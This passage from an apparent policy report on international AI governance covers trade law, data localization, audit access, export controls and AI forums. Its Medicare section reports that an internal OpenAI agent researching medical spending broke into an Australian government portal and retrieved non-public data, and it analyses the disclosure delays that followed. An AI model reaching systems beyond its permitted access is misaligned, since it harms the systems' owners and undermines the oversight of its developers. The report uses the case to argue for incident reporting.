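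Foreign suppliers can also try to influence a rule before it is adopted. When SDAIA opened its draft risk framework to consultation, the International Trade Administration encouraged American companies to comment, partly to align the framework with global best practice. Commenting on a draft costs less than writing a crosswalk afterwards, but it favours companies that can afford to follow consultations in many countries.

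### Audits and incident reports

An auditor in Toronto checking a hiring tool in Riyadh would want to see the applicants' records and the tool's scores and logs. Opening those records in Canada can count as sending them abroad, as remote access did in TikTok's case in Ireland. An approved contract may allow the employer to share the records, but not if they contain restricted government information.

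A similar dispute over financial auditing lasted more than a decade. China's government limited American inspectors' access to the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets and national sovereignty. The two sides settled it in 2022, after the US Congress had threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges, and the inspectors read the files in Hong Kong.

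AI auditors can also run the test where the data is stored. The Toronto auditor could supply a program that runs on the employer's server in Riyadh and sends back only totals, such as how many men and women the tool shortlisted. These totals are enough to calculate a selection ratio, but they're less useful for finding out why the ratio is low, because the auditor can't read the rejected applications. Totals can also identify people in small groups, for example if only one woman over 60 applied.

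Incident data is also hard to combine across borders because governments collect different things. China's generative AI measures require companies to report illegal output, the EU's rules concern serious harm, and India's proposed database would rely on voluntary reports. Differences in the merged data would therefore reflect reporting rules more than the AI systems themselves. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format with 29 criteria, including the type of harm and the system involved. Governments could use it without sharing personal data, but it would not capture unreported incidents.

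### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
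|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

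OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that, at that stage, nobody was believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the breach might have affected three other government systems.

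Three delays made up those 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Only better monitoring would have shortened that delay. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, which a legal deadline could have shortened. If the company had been required to warn the agency within 72 hours of recording the incident, the email would have arrived by 15 August. Australia was responsible for the last nine days, because the warning moved slowly from the inbox OpenAI had written to, which was for security tips from the public, to the people who coordinate a national response.

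Existing reporting laws fit the Medicare case badly. OAIC's *Statement on MediSecure data breach* (2024), which concerns an earlier incident, describes Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme. The scheme requires organizations covered by the Privacy Act to notify people whose personal information a serious breach exposes. It is designed for organizations that lose data, but in the Medicare case the intruder's developer knew about the breach, the victim didn't, and there was no sign that personal information had leaked. The EU and California both require some AI developers to report serious incidents, but to their own authorities, which would not have had to notify the Australian government.

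Governments solved a similar problem after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, when the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days while radioactive material drifted across Europe. Within five months they had negotiated a convention that obliges a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and they didn't have to agree on how to build a reactor to do so. An equivalent for AI would need a definition of a reportable incident, a deadline for reporting and an official in each country who can be reached at any hour. It could also oblige governments to make their own developers report, since a developer may be the only party that knows about an incident.

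Australia's government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for it. A national law would help officials enforce a reporting duty against companies that do business in Australia, but it would be less effective against an AI agent from a small foreign laboratory with no Australian customers.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how governments can use safety and ethics requirements to favour domestic companies. Two agreements matter most.

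The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, such as a medical scanner with built-in AI. Governments must treat foreign and domestic products alike and restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety. They must base their rules on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate, and they must give other members a chance to comment on important drafts. The EU notified other members of its draft AI Act in 2021. The agreement also encourages governments to accept foreign test results, but only if they consider the foreign procedures good enough.

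A hiring tool that runs online is more likely to count as a service, which puts it under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. That agreement requires governments to treat foreign suppliers equally mainly in the sectors they have promised to open. Governments can also rely on exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order, health or privacy, as long as they don't use these measures for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

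A gambling case shows how the exceptions work. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its companies from offering online betting to Americans. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. But the United States lost on one point, because it couldn't show that its ban on remote betting also applied to American companies taking bets on horse races. By the same reasoning, a government could probably defend a bias test for every hiring tool on its market, but it would struggle to defend one that only foreign tools had to pass.

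These rules have two large gaps. One is government purchasing, which mostly falls outside both agreements and under a separate procurement agreement that the Gulf states, China and India haven't joined. A Canadian company would therefore have little basis in WTO law to challenge a preference for seal holders in Dubai's public contracts. The EU has joined, so its pending cloud proposal needs a justification. The procurement agreement has an exception for public order, which may explain why the proposal would have member states identify the activities that preserve public order.

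Enforcement is the other gap. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which now has no judges and has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, unless both sides have accepted a substitute appeal process.

Newer trade agreements deal with data localization directly.

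| Agreement | Rule on local servers | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP), 2018 | Governments can't require local servers as a condition of doing business | Public-policy measures that go no further than needed |
| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, 2020 | The same ban | No specific public-policy exception, though general trade exceptions apply |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, 2022, which includes China | The same ban | Each government judges for itself what is necessary |
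| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement, signed in 2025 | The same ban | Public-policy measures, and the EU's privacy rules |

The exceptions in regional trade agreements matter more than the ban on data restrictions. China can keep its data rules under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership because the agreement lets it decide whether they are necessary. China and the UAE have also applied to join the CPTPP, under which China would have to defend its rules before a panel. Even the CPTPP does not cover public procurement or information that governments hold, so rules like Saudi Arabia's on the state's own data would still be allowed.

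American support for banning data localization has weakened. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its backing for data-flow rules in WTO talks on electronic commerce, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text other members settled on in 2024 does not ban localization.

Trade agreements can also limit safety checks. Several stop governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends this to algorithms, with an exception for a specific investigation or inspection. A regulator can use the exception to investigate a hiring tool it suspects of discrimination, but it's less clear that it can examine every hiring tool before sale. Officials can avoid the problem by testing the tool on sample job applications, which doesn't require the code.

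### American export promotion and Chinese export controls

Governments can spread their rules by exporting technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data systems to models, security measures and applications. A country that buys a package also gets its American suppliers' documentation, testing methods and default settings. If many countries buy these packages, their practices will become more alike without a treaty.

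The United States has built a diplomatic network around this trade. According to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit*, the UAE and 35 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunities at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with secure supply chains for AI.

The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) offers to help create shared international standards while accelerating "the development of indigenous AI tools". These aims are compatible as long as foreign tools can meet the same standards. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024) adds that aligning foreign policy with global standards would help Emirati companies deal with AI's challenges internationally.

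On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

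The proposal could clash with other countries' localization rules. Suppose a Saudi ministry wants to use a restricted Chinese model on sensitive government documents. Saudi cloud rules require the documents to stay in the Kingdom, so the model would have to run there, and the Chinese developer might need an export licence. The ministry could use the model over the internet without a licence, but that would send the documents to China. Although each rule is understandable by itself, together they give the ministry a reason to choose an open Chinese model, a domestic model or an American one installed locally.

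Export controls can also obstruct testing. A foreign safety institute may need the exporting government's permission to examine a restricted model on its own computers, and a government that regards the model as a strategic asset has a reason to refuse.

### Who has joined which forum

| Text or forum | Who takes part | What it leaves to each government |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 states adopted it | Whether to legislate, and how to enforce anything |
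| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | OECD members, the EU and some other states, including Saudi Arabia | How to carry out the principles, often only "as appropriate" |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified it | How to deal with private companies; national security activities are exempt |
| India summit declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organizations by the end of the summit | Whether to join any of its voluntary initiatives |
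| UN Global Dialogue, from July 2026 | Open to all UN members | Everything, since it adopts no binding rules |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 founding members | Which rules to align; the founding agreement sets no AI safety standard |

According to *AI Governance in the GCC States*, none of the six Gulf states had joined the OECD Recommendation on AI in January 2025, but Saudi Arabia joined that June, as reported in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). The study also found that none had joined the Council of Europe treaty on AI. That is still true, since the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not list any Gulf state, China or India among the signatories.

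The study also lists all six states as taking part in UNESCO's Recommendation and a 2024 UN resolution, but this reveals little about Gulf policy. Trends MENA's *193 countries adopt first global pact on Artificial Intelligence ethics* notes that responsibility for applying UNESCO's Recommendation lies with each country, and the UN resolution passed without a vote. A government had to do something unusual to stay out. (The United States, which rejoined UNESCO in 2023, is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.)

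It is unclear whether the UAE will follow Saudi Arabia in adhering to the OECD Recommendation. In February 2026 it signed a memorandum with the OECD on aligning with the organization's standards, but the main areas they announced were public governance, environmental policy, tourism and innovation (OECD, 2026).

Hardly any major government is outside the consensus on AI principles. The OECD (2024) did not list China or India among the eight non-members that adhered to its AI principles at the end of 2023, but both belong to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019. India is also a member of the Global Partnership on AI, which is now part of the OECD's work, and Saudi Arabia joined that partnership in February 2026, according to the OECD.

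The Council of Europe treaty is the only one of these texts that would bind governments to specific duties on AI and human rights. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, to take effect. Even then, governments could choose how to handle private companies. In their declarations, Norway says it will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, the EU says it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

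The declaration from India's AI summit gained far wider support because it required less of its signatories. The United States and China both endorsed it, although the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. The Indian declaration focuses on access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its initiatives are voluntary, so a ministry that wanted to protect domestic AI companies could endorse all of it without changing any rules.

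The UN's Global Dialogue includes countries that groups of richer countries leave out. The OECD has urged it to promote compatibility between national approaches. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks the UN's current work can't produce binding rules on AI and argues that this leaves room for China's organization.

That organization has grown quickly. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries among them. Oman also signed, and its Foreign Ministry's *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) lists the reasons as access to research, technology and other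 members' expertise. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, followed within about two weeks, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China ratified the agreement in November, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites a foreign ministry briefing.

The organization's tasks include aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and matching supply with demand among its members. This agreement, too, therefore covers both industrial policy and safety. It takes effect after three ratifications. The organization's council seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members are present. If all 38 founders joined, 26 would have to be present, and 18 of them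 could carry a vote. Magliveras warns that with only three members, one vote in favour could be enough. With two members present, that could happen only if the other abstained, because two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two.

These memberships overlap. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe treaty and the agreement on China's organization. Brazil and Serbia, which belong to the Global Partnership on AI, also signed the agreement in Shanghai. Governments can join both sides because neither yet asks for anything the other forbids. They would face a harder choice if China's organization adopted a technical standard for, say, government chatbots and the EU required a different one.

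### Different rules or a common minimum

Countries have good reasons to keep different rules. Labour law, languages and ideas of fair treatment vary, and a hiring test suited to Germany may miss caste discrimination in India. Regulators also know little about which AI rules work, and different rules let them compare results. A single global test would also miss the same biased tools everywhere. If two tests each miss 30 percent of biased tools, and their misses are unrelated, only 9 percent of biased tools will pass both. Real tests tend to miss some of the same problems, so adding a second test still helps, but by less than this.

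Differences between national rules hurt small countries the most. Suppose the Toronto company's hiring tool could earn $150,000 in Bahrain and $5 million in India before the cost of meeting local rules. If each country requires its own $200,000 test, the company will sell in India and skip Bahrain. If Bahrain accepts the Indian test and charges $10,000 to check the paperwork, the company will sell in both. A Bahraini developer might prefer the separate test, but it would leave Bahraini employers with fewer products to choose from.

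In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) argues that self-sufficiency in AI is impossible for most countries, and treats interoperability as part of sovereignty. This is persuasive for a country like Bahrain, which has more influence over AI if it can switch between foreign suppliers than if only one is willing to meet its rules. A country with a very large market can set more demanding rules.

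Supporters of a common minimum worry about harms that cross borders. When an agent from an American company breaks into an Australian server, Australian voters have no say over the rules in the laboratory where it ran. If the company's home government keeps those rules weak to help domestic companies, people abroad bear part of the risk. The case for a shared rule is strongest for such harms. It is weak for hiring tools, because when one discriminates in Lisbon, its victims are mostly in Portugal, and Portuguese voters can press for a better rule.

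Such a minimum could be short, requiring developers to contain agents during tests, assess models for severe dangers and promptly notify any government whose systems an agent has entered. Officials wouldn't need to agree on privacy, culture or local jobs first. China's safety framework and the EU's code of practice already have some common ground, since both cover loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons.

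Agreeing on tests for those dangers will be harder than listing them. A detailed test for help with biological weapons could be useful to someone trying to build one, and a government that shares its results may reveal what its best models can do. Incident notices carry less of both risks. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described how the agent got in and what it read, and the agency could act on it without knowing how the model worked.
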